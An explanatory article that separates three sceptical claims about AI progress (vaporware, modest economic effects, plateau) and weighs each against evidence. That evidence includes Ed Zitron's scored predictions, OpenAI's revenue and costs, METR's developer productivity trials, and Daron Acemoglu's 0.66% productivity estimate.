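# Three sceptical claims about AI progress: that it is vaporware, that its effects will be modest, and that it will stop at its current level

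## What the three claims say and how each can be tested

Scepticism about AI progress is the view that artificial intelligence does less, changes less or will improve less than its developers and many commentators expect. The current debate is mostly about large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. They can then answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out multi-step tasks. The debate grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it involves economists, computer scientists, journalists and investors.

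Sceptics make three different claims about AI. The vaporware claim is that AI does not do what its sellers describe. Vaporware is a product that a company announces and sells on promises but that does not exist or does not work as described. The modest-effects claim is that AI works but will change the economy and daily life only a little. The plateau claim is that AI will get no better than it is now.

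This way of sorting the arguments comes from no particular author, though two writers come close to it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, lists three forms of denial, which are that AI is incompetent, that it merely matches patterns without understanding, and that its economic impact will be small. He does not list the claim that AI will plateau. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts people's public statements about AI by how effective they think it is and by the path they expect it to follow, which she splits into technical progress, adoption and impact.

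The technology columnist Ed Zitron holds the vaporware view. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument, quotes his complaint that "AI isn't actually doing very much". Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, expects modest effects. Fortune reports that he rejects the idea that generative AI is about to eliminate large parts of white-collar work, and that he compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows while the meat shrinks. The economist Daron Acemoglu has a similar expectation, and his numerical estimate is small.

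The plateau claim is often put as a question. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He asked because companies had changed how they built their models. Up to GPT-4, the large gains had come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. When bigger pretraining runs began to yield smaller gains, companies turned to refining finished models for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car after the factory has stopped designing faster ones.

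### Why the claims are separate

Newport also wrote that none of this made the tools worthless, and named programming and search among their uses. So he considered a plateau possible but rejected the claim that AI is vaporware. The critic Molly White finds AI tools handy for some things but objects to the "yawning gap" between that usefulness and the stories AI companies tell. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who has most often predicted trouble for language models, told the journalist Casey Newton that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve", though perhaps by other methods, according to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts sceptics into several camps, one of which is researchers who use language models in their own work and do not think they are fake.

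The vaporware claim conflicts with the usual argument for a plateau, Newport's included, which is that AI made real gains and these have begun to shrink. Someone who thinks there were never any real gains can still say that AI will not improve, but cannot use shrinking gains as evidence.

People often hold the three claims together, and the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) suggests in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* that this is because of their feelings about AI. In December 2025 she reviewed people's predictions for the year and found that those based on mood had done badly. Piper considers it reasonable to dislike AI, but says that dislike leads people to assume it must be incompetent or useless or both, which she calls "separate questions". She says that people who like technology, in turn, assume AI will make everyone richer as smoothly as they remember the internet doing.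 This is an impression from reading predictions and doesn't show whether any particular sceptic is wrong, but it is a reason to consider each claim separately.

### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

Suppose a model can reconcile a firm's accounts by matching each line of the bank statement to an invoice and flagging any that have no match. This is a capability, meaning something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An accountant could check it with old statements whose correct reconciliation is already on file.

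Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and firms. Before a firm uses an AI model for accounting, someone has to hear of it, pay for it, connect it to the firm's bank and accounting software, and decide who checks its work and who is responsible for a wrong tax return. Thousands of firms may never complete these steps, even if the model passes every test.

The economic effect comes last, and it can be small. Suppose the firm has 40 employees on 40-hour weeks, and its one bookkeeper spends half the week on reconciliation. That is 20 hours out of 1,600. If the model takes over the job and checking its work takes five hours, the firm saves 15 hours, a little under 1% of its labour. If one such firm in ten adopts the model, the saving across all of them is about 0.09%. Even a flawless, instant model could save a firm at most the original 20 hours, or 1.25%. Speeding up one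 part of a process can never save more than the time that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Output per worker rises only if the firm uses the saved hours to produce something customers pay for, or produces as much with less labour.

The figures are invented, but real cases follow the same pattern. Mounk cites studies suggesting that AI now matches the most skilled doctors at diagnosis and at interpreting complicated test results, while medical practice has changed little because regulation is strict and doctors have a strong incentive to avoid being replaced. Morris's example is self-driving taxis, which have a better safety record than human drivers but have spread much more slowly than people first predicted.

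In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimates the delay, which he calls the "diffusion gap" and defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. He compares it with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs. These are one person's judgements, but they show that a forecaster can expect AI to become very capable and still expect a long wait before it is widely used.

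Society can also adopt AI widely before it works well. Critics who call AI ineffective and also warn that society will adopt it too quickly are therefore not necessarily contradicting themselves, although Morris sees a conflict. Firms often buy bad software, and a bookkeeping model that invents invoices does more damage as more offices install it.

### Benchmarks, training compute and jaggedness

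Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. On TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model answers truthfully, the best score rose from 58% in 2022 to 91.1% in January 2025, against 94% for people, according to *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Such a rise is good evidence that something improved, but it is harder to say what. The questions may have been in a model's training data, and even if they weren't, the score covers only the tasks on the test. CFG takes an example from Narayanan and Kapoor: doing well on the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Scores also stop rising once models approach full marks, even if the models keep improving, and this can look like a plateau in ability.

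Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and more of it has generally produced better models. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold each year. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a year later the same performance takes roughly 35% of the compute, according to the same estimates. Spending and efficiency both raise capability, so someone who predicts a plateau has to expect both trends to falter or to stop improving models.

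Jaggedness means that AI is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar or easier. Morris notes that this pattern differs greatly from that of people, so human intuition leads us to overestimate AI on some tasks and underestimate it on others. A person who can solve a research problem in mathematics can certainly count the letters in a word, but a model that solves the same problem may miscount them. Someone can therefore use real examples to argue either that AI is useless or that it is brilliant, by selecting only its failures or only its successes.

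### What counts as evidence

| Claim | What follows if it is true | What would count against it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaporware | Independent users cannot get the results that sellers describe | Outsiders repeatedly get those results on fresh tasks, with errors and costs no worse than a skilled person's | Rising share prices, or a demonstration that the seller staged |
| Modest effects | Output per worker, employment and daily routines stay near their earlier trends over a stated period | A clear break from those trends within the period that other causes do not explain | A high benchmark score, or heavy spending on data centres |
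| Plateau | New models fail at the same tasks as today's best | Later models succeed at varied tasks that defeated every model when the sceptic spoke | A lower price for the same ability, or more people using it |

Falling share prices also do not show that a product fails to work. The Argument cites the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors lost most of the money they put into companies such as Pets.com, but the internet later became at least as big as they had imagined. AI companies could likewise go bankrupt even if their models reconciled accounts well.

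How to test the vaporware claim depends on which description the product has to match. Newport quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI is starting to get better than humans at "almost all intellectual tasks". A model could fall well short of that and still be worth its subscription price, which is roughly White's position. The test depends just as much on how reliable the product has to be. Zitron, in *I Will Never Respect A Website* on Where's Your Ed At, gives no credit to a product that "can't do the right thing every time". Morris would compare the error rate with that of the people who do the job now. Morris's standard is better for most purposes, since firms employ human bookkeepers even though they make mistakes. Zitron's is reasonable where nobody will check the output and a single error would do serious damage.

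The claim that AI's effects will be modest is hard to test early, because flat productivity in a technology's first years is consistent with both a small effect and a large one that has not arrived yet. Mounk argues that technologies with large effects across many industries tend to be slow, because firms must reorganise before they gain much. That may be right, but without a date the argument could be used to excuse any disappointing result, so both sides need to name a year and the size of effect they expect by then. Piper describes a chart, drawn from an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, with three widely different scenarios for real GDP per person by 2034: about ten times today's level, close to the existing trend, or zero because humanity is extinct. Greater capability also does not translate into output at a fixed rate. Acemoglu asks what it would mean to "double AI's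 capabilities" and how that would make a customer service representative better at the job, a question Zitron repeats in Where's Your Ed At's *Pop Culture*.

A prediction of a plateau also needs a date and a statement of what will stop. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits and finds that AI "is not yet paying its way". Scaling means making models and their training runs larger. Capability can keep rising through other methods after scaling slows, and whether AI pays its way is a financial question.

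In Raffel's version of the claim, progress can stop without reaching a technical limit. Around 1965 aircraft had been getting faster for years, and Boeing's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and the noise. Language models might stop in the same way, when a better one no longer justifies the exponentially growing cost. This is a serious argument, but its weakness is that "better" depends on what the buyer wants the model for. Raffel doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics. That is surely true, but the buyers who decide whether a larger model gets built may want it for research or software.

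### Continued progress and human-level AI

Rejecting the plateau claim only requires believing that some later model will do things that today's models cannot. Believing that human-level AI is near is a far stronger position. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), sets out the strongest position, the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly surpass the most capable humans and transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each part of this position combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A reader can therefore accept the direction while doubting the speed.

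Many people in the field give weight to more than one outcome. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they had improved only in "normal" ways after five. Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, leaving a 25% chance that it comes later or never. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, as calling a wall a "clear possibility" and a stall "a minority scenario".

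Much of the public debate treats the two questions as one. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects a still jagged AGI within a couple of years, while Marcus objects that society is betting about a trillion dollars on AGI being close. Marcus could be right to object even if models keep improving for another decade.

Newton's account of the view that AI is "fake and sucks" contains a similar shift from one claim to another. In this account, people who hold the view start by saying that language models cannot become superintelligent, add that scaling brings diminishing returns and that the limits are permanent, and conclude that the products will never be good enough for most people to pay for. The conclusion does not follow from the first claim, because a firm will pay for a model that reconciles its accounts whether or not the same method leads to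 superintelligence. Marcus's reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called Newton's division of the debate into "fake and sucks" and "real and dangerous" a false dichotomy.

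## Ed Zitron's predictions that AI is vaporware

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and presents the podcast Better Offline. Since early 2024 he has argued that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and video, has no real product, will not get better and costs more than customers will ever pay for it. His posts are long and angry, and they contain several predictions specific enough to check.

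### Zitron's case

In *Have We Reached Peak AI?* (March 2024), Zitron asked what AI can do and answered "not that much, and not much more in the future". He had met one person in the previous year who used ChatGPT, a writer looking for synonyms. By February 2025 OpenAI was reporting 400 million weekly users. He attributed that number to two years of constant press coverage. That month, in *There Is No AI Revolution*, he argued that a real industry has several competing companies, lasting revenue and products that many people use, and that generative AI had only ChatGPT. He accepted in the same post that people use language models to write code, search documents, draft and summarise. His position is that the software exists but does far less than its sellers describe, which also counts as vaporware.

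He expected AI to stop improving partly because developers were running out of text to train on and making models larger was bringing smaller gains. He also thought that hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, set a permanent limit. Nothing in the process of predicting text checks whether the result is true. His *Godot Isn't Making it* (December 2024) concluded that the problem might never go away and that it made the technology unsuitable for many business tasks. In November 2025 he told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that models weren't improving and would always be much as they were then (Bateman and Zitron, 2025, *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*).

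Zitron's financial argument starts from the cost of inference, the computing that a model does each time it answers. A social network can add a user for almost nothing, but every answer from ChatGPT occupies expensive chips. Zitron wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI loses money on every prompt, including those of paying subscribers. If that were true, each new customer would add to the loss, and raising prices to cover the cost would drive customers away. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, considers the rest of Zitron's case to depend on the claim that OpenAI loses money on every prompt.

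### Dan Luu's scoring of the record

In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu went through Zitron's predictions and judged him "wrong on roughly everything". According to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, read or skimmed the linked posts, and removed entries that ChatGPT seemed to have misread. Luu then dropped predictions that no outcome could refute and those that had not yet come due.

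Luu also left out near-certain predictions. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money within 12 to 24 months. OpenAI raised the money, so the statement was true, but a company whose costs exceed its revenue always has to do one or the other. Luu excluded such statements because they can make a poor forecaster look accurate. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, shows how. It is the square of the gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who puts 99.9% on an event that never happens scores 0.998. Adding nine truisms at 99.9% would bring the average for all ten down to about 0.1, which looks better than the 0.25 for answering "50%" every time, although the forecaster got the only hard question wrong.

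Luu also examined Zitron's reasoning. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu also cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and left out the first ten days of February.

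Luu scored the predictions alone and thought Zitron's writing was nonsense, and nobody has repeated the scoring independently. ChatGPT may have favoured the most quotable predictions, and removing vague or safe ones leaves the boldest, which are more likely to fail. Zitron rarely gives probabilities, so Luu inferred his confidence from his language. Luu expects the post to contain several errors and has already corrected one, about which OpenAI model a prediction referred to. A percentage of hits and misses from this list would therefore mean little, but anyone can check individual predictions against Zitron's posts. Here are six of them, with their outcomes.

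| Date | What Zitron wrote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI has "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes", which will savage big technology companies' revenue | Wrong. Revenue at Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft grew by 14% to 22% in both 2024 and 2025, by Luu's figures |
| March 2024 | "Hallucinations are not going away", so AI will not do much more than it does now | Right that models still make things up, wrong about the consequence |
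| February 2025 | Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 is "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired" | Wrong. Gemini reached 750 million, according to Luu |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's revenue targets for 2027, from $12 billion to $34.5 billion, are "obscene and fantastical" | Not yet due, but by July 2026 revenue was running at $65 billion a year |
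| April 2025 | Forecasts that OpenAI will make $13 billion in 2025 and $29 billion in 2026 are "utterly ridiculous" | Wrong for 2025, when it made $13.07 billion, and probably wrong for 2026 |
| April 2025 | He would be "stunned" if SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, used $3 billion of OpenAI's services that year | Right. SoftBank accounted for $862 million |

The SoftBank forecast in Zitron's *Reality Check* shows that "roughly everything" is too strong. He also expected OpenAI's next major model to underwhelm, and Fortune (2025) reports that many observers thought GPT-5 did. But his misses are more serious because they concern his main claims, that AI would not improve and that the revenue would not come.

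In December 2024, Zitron said that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", which is his best-known line on improvement. Luu did not score it because it describes the past. In January 2026, Zitron said that the models themselves were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that these statements together imply almost no change between December 2023 and January 2026. Zitron could reply that the first statement was about products and that no new product had matched ChatGPT, but the second was about models. Luu describes using AI in 2026 to build a new text-search engine, including its own compiler, with only minutes of human time. Luu thinks experts would have charged more than a million dollars for that work before language models. This is one programmer's example, but it is hard to reconcile with no progress, and by mid-2026 Zitron himself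 had conceded some limited improvement.

Zitron was right that a model's single answer may be a hallucination, but he did not allow for software that checks answers and tries again. As early as 2024, Luu noted that a program could run a model's code, return the errors and ask again until the code passed its tests. If a model gets a task wrong 30% of the time, its attempts are independent and the test catches every mistake, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. In practice, attempts tend to share mistakes and tests miss some, so the gain is smaller. The method also needs an easy way to check answers, which exists for much of programming but not for most legal or medical advice, so Zitron's objection is still a good one for those uses.

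The Gemini prediction failed partly because Zitron relied on tracking firms' estimates of 18 million monthly users of the app and 47.3 million visitors to the website in January 2025. A few months later, Google told a court that Gemini had about 350 million users, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users*. Alphabet's report for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), gives more than 650 million, so Google passed its target months early.

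Zitron replied in April 2025 that Google had got its 350 million users by replacing its older Assistant with Gemini. This is a fair point about how to interpret user counts. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* notes that the count includes people who opened Gemini only once in a month, though it excludes use of the model in Google Search or Gmail. But Zitron's reply undermines his original prediction, because if Google can gain hundreds of millions of users by changing a default, a target of 500 million was realistic.

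### Current users, revenue and costs

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August. Most users pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, or about one paying subscriber for every eighteen weekly users.

Revenue has grown even faster. In August 2026 Zitron cited reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $40 billion and that Anthropic's had reached $47 billion in May and $65 billion by the end of July. Together the latest figures come to about $105 billion, more than double the "$50 billion industry" he had described in April 2025. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year, and OpenAI calculates it by multiplying the revenue from its last four weeks by 12. Zitron objects that a company can choose an unusually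 good month. That is a fair reason to prefer figures for whole years, but one good month does not explain growth on this scale.

OpenAI's 2026 revenue can be estimated from the same reports at about $30 billion, slightly above the forecast that Zitron ridiculed. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, and its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by early March. The estimate assumes that revenue ran at that rate from April to mid-August and at an annualised $40 billion afterwards. OpenAI can still fall short of its own plans. SoftBank's shares dropped 10% in April 2026 on a report that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

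The best evidence on costs comes from Zitron himself. In June 2026 he published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. A source had leaked them to him, and he had shared them with the Financial Times to confirm that they were genuine.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models for customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
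| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI kept 28% of its revenue in 2024 and 43% in 2025 after subtracting the cost of revenue. Lovely argues that this refutes the claim that OpenAI loses money by serving customers. A firm that loses money on each customer goes bankrupt faster as it grows, but one that makes money on each can in principle grow until it covers its fixed costs. OpenAI's fixed costs are mostly for training new models.

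The accounts may understate the cost of answering questions. According to documents Zitron reported earlier, OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on inference from January 2024 to September 2025. That is more than the $10.15 billion listed in the accounts as cost of revenue for all of 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI probably records some inference under another heading. But even if its entire 2025 sales and marketing budget went on answering free users, the total cost of answering questions that year would be $13.23 billion, about the same as revenue, whereas Zitron said in November 2025 that inference cost two or three times revenue. Whatever the average, OpenAI may well lose money on its heaviest users.

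OpenAI is still unprofitable. At its 2025 margin, it would have needed about $62 billion of revenue, nearly five times what it took in, to cover that year's other costs, and those costs are rising.

### Where AI fell short of its description

The strongest evidence that a product is vaporware is a careful test in which it fails to do what people say it does. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran such a test in early 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. On those tasks, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

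The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The trial included few people, so the estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 2% to 39% longer. The mistaken belief matters at least as much as the slowdown, because much of the evidence that AI helps at work consists of people's own impressions. However, the developers already knew their code extremely well, so an assistant had less to add than it would for a newcomer.

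METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, although the margin of error for both figures included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks. The earlier slowdown was a real result for the tools of early 2025, but the follow-up suggests that it did not last, although it does not show how large the gain has become.

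AI agents were a clearer case of a product that did not match its description. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His colleague Kevin Weil gave the examples of filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had overpredicted and proposed calling this the "Decade of the Agent". Zitron had written in April 2025 that OpenAI's agents could not consistently do anything. That was close to true for general office work but not for programming, where Newport considers agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex impressively good at multi-step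 tasks.

These failures support the claim that particular products were vaporware at a particular time. The claim extends to generative AI as a whole only if one ignores the programming tools, and to later years only if one assumes that the agents did not improve.

The analyst Benedict Evans makes a more careful criticism, which Willison (2026) quotes. Evans argues that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. OpenAI refers to a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans says this sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the company has no clear fit between its product and what people want. He accepts that the models work but questions whether most people need them. Only changes in how people use AI could therefore refute his criticism, however much test scores improve.

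### Overvalued companies and products that do not work

A financial bubble exists when investors pay far more for companies than their future profits will justify. A bubble can form even when the product works, as the dot-com boom showed. In the Carnegie interview, Bateman asked Zitron whether believing in an AI bubble requires believing that the technology is bad. Zitron answered that the technology does somewhat interesting things in some cases, but that the finances override any hope for it. By 2026 he was denying any return from AI, including "productivity gains, or anything tangible or measurable", in a post that the Miami Herald quotes.

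A sensible argument connects the two. If a company sells something for less than it costs, the number of buyers shows only that the product is worth the low price. Zitron says that subscribers paying OpenAI $200 a month can use up to $14,000 worth of computing at list prices. Their enthusiasm is evidence that the service is worth $200, but little evidence of whether they would pay much more. This argument is about what the product is worth, though, not whether it works. A railway that spends $80 to carry each passenger and charges $50 will run out of money, but its trains still arrive until then. OpenAI's accounts also suggest that it does not generally underprice its services.

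Much of the financial argument holds even if AI is useful. The Argument maintains that a case for a bubble must rest on revenue projections, because a company can make embarrassing mistakes and still earn plenty of money. OpenAI's projections are extreme. It expects revenue of $284 billion in 2030, and The Information, which reported that figure, asks how anyone can take forecasts that far ahead seriously. In 2025 OpenAI projected $100 billion for 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly.

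OpenAI's spending commitments are just as large. According to Fortune (2025), HSBC expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, and to be $207 billion short of the money it needs. In August 2026, Zitron estimated that OpenAI's obligations would total more than $800 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI expects to lose $115 billion before it makes a profit, nearly four times the previous record, which Lovely says was Uber's. It might manage this, since its revenue has grown faster than Zitron thought possible, but it needs investors to keep supplying very large sums for years.

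Zitron is also right that the risk reaches beyond one company. Of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, $110 billion came from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon also sells OpenAI computing, and OpenAI's data centres run largely on Nvidia's chips, so some of the money returns to both companies as sales. If OpenAI failed, they would lose a customer as well as an investment. The Bank of England has a similar concern. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

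The Bank's warning could be right even if AI works well, because lenders can lose money on a useful product if they financed too much of it too early. Luu makes the same point about the failure of particular companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, other firms could still use the capabilities of today's models. The collapse would mainly change who profits from those capabilities, though it could also slow the development of new models.

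## Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add little to productivity

AI can work as described and still change the economy very little. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it as their main measure of technical progress. The paper's first draft came out in April 2024, so the estimate runs to about 2034.

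Other forecasters expected far more. Acemoglu cited two of them in an article for Project Syndicate. Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade, and the McKinsey Global Institute thought it could add 3 to 4 percentage points to annual growth through 2040. Acemoglu's own estimate is that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. This is larger than the gain in TFP because firms invest in more equipment when it becomes more productive. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so AI's contribution over ten years would equal four to six months of normal growth.

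### The calculation step by step

Acemoglu relies on the economist Charles Hulten's rule that the economy's productivity gain equals the share of output affected times the average cost saving. If payroll work makes up 2% of the economy's costs and new software makes it 25% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, and use the resources it saves to produce more.

The rule is accurate only for small changes, because large ones alter the cost shares it relies on. If payroll became 90% cheaper and firms needed no more of it, it would fall to about 0.2% of costs, and then halving its cost would save only 0.1%.

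Acemoglu starts with the tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, which make up about 20% of the economy, weighted by share of GDP. Automating many of them would cost more than it saved. A study of computer vision had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the work that vision systems could do, and Acemoglu applied the same proportion to AI in general. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy's work, which many news stories round to 5%. This is a share of tasks, but the headline of Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* wrongly describes it as a share of jobs.

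For the saving on each task, he averaged the results of two experiments. In one, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. In the other, ChatGPT cut the time that professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40%. The average is 27%. But wages are only part of what a task costs, since it also needs equipment and buildings. Acemoglu puts labour's share at 53.5% for the exposed tasks, so saving 27% of the labour saves 14.4% of the total cost. The whole sum is

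0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The first draft used a labour share of 57%, which gave an estimate of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract containing that figure.

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because both experiments studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, success is obvious and the right action depends little on circumstances. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient and the doctor may never learn whether it was right. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowered the first draft's estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%, and the later version's from 0.66% to 0.53%. The first draft's reduction would follow, for example, if 30% of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved a quarter as much on them as on easy ones.

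### Which assumption matters most

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs in 2024 and got 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from MIT's Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares the two calculations. The middle rows below are illustrations. Each of the first three replaces one of Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's and keeps the rest, and the fourth shows the result if AI does the affected work without any labour.

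| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 60% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 2.0% |
| More of them profitable | 20% | 50% | 27% | 53.5% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving on each | 20% | 23% | 40% | 53.5% | 1.0% |
| No labour needed on affected tasks | 20% | 23% | 100% | 53.5% | 2.5% |
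| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's estimate depends most on the share of tasks exposed to AI, then on the share of those that are profitable to automate, and less on the saving per task. Even if AI did all the tasks in his estimate without human labour, TFP would rise by only 2.5%, because those tasks make up less than 5% of the economy's work. Better models would therefore raise the estimate mainly by increasing the number of tasks that AI can do and that are worth automating.

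The 23% figure looks like the weakest input. A firm usually had to develop and train a vision system for one use, which is expensive, whereas it can rent a single language model for hundreds of tasks. That suggests the share is higher for language models, although firms still have to pay to connect them to other software and check their work.

Acemoglu's 27% figure for savings has held up better. METR's follow-up trial found smaller savings in programming, a field where AI is strong. Even if those results understate the benefit, they give little reason to think that 27% was far too low for the tools of the time.

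### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's paper lists four ways AI could raise productivity, and the forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* discusses each one. AI can take over more tasks, help workers with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, and create new tasks. His 0.66% estimate includes only the first two.

The most important omission from Acemoglu's estimate may be the new tasks that AI makes possible, which he himself considers valuable. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said the real way for AI to complement people was to let them do things they could not do before, and compared this to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He leaves such tasks out because nobody yet knows what they will be. A similar calculation for the internet in 1995 would have included savings on post but not the benefits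 of online search. This approach is reasonable for an estimate based on existing evidence, but it makes the result less suitable as a forecast.

Acemoglu's estimate also omits faster research. It covers a one-time gain from AI making a set of tasks cheaper, while faster research could add to growth every year. If AI added just 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth this way, TFP would be about 1% higher after ten years, which is more than his entire estimate.

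However, parts of research may resist automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes the economist Charles Jones's work on such bottlenecks. If AI made half the steps in developing a drug instantaneous but clinical trials still took as long as they do now, development would at best become twice as fast. The same paper cites a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Discoveries also take years to become products, so leaving research out of an estimate matters less over ten years than over thirty.

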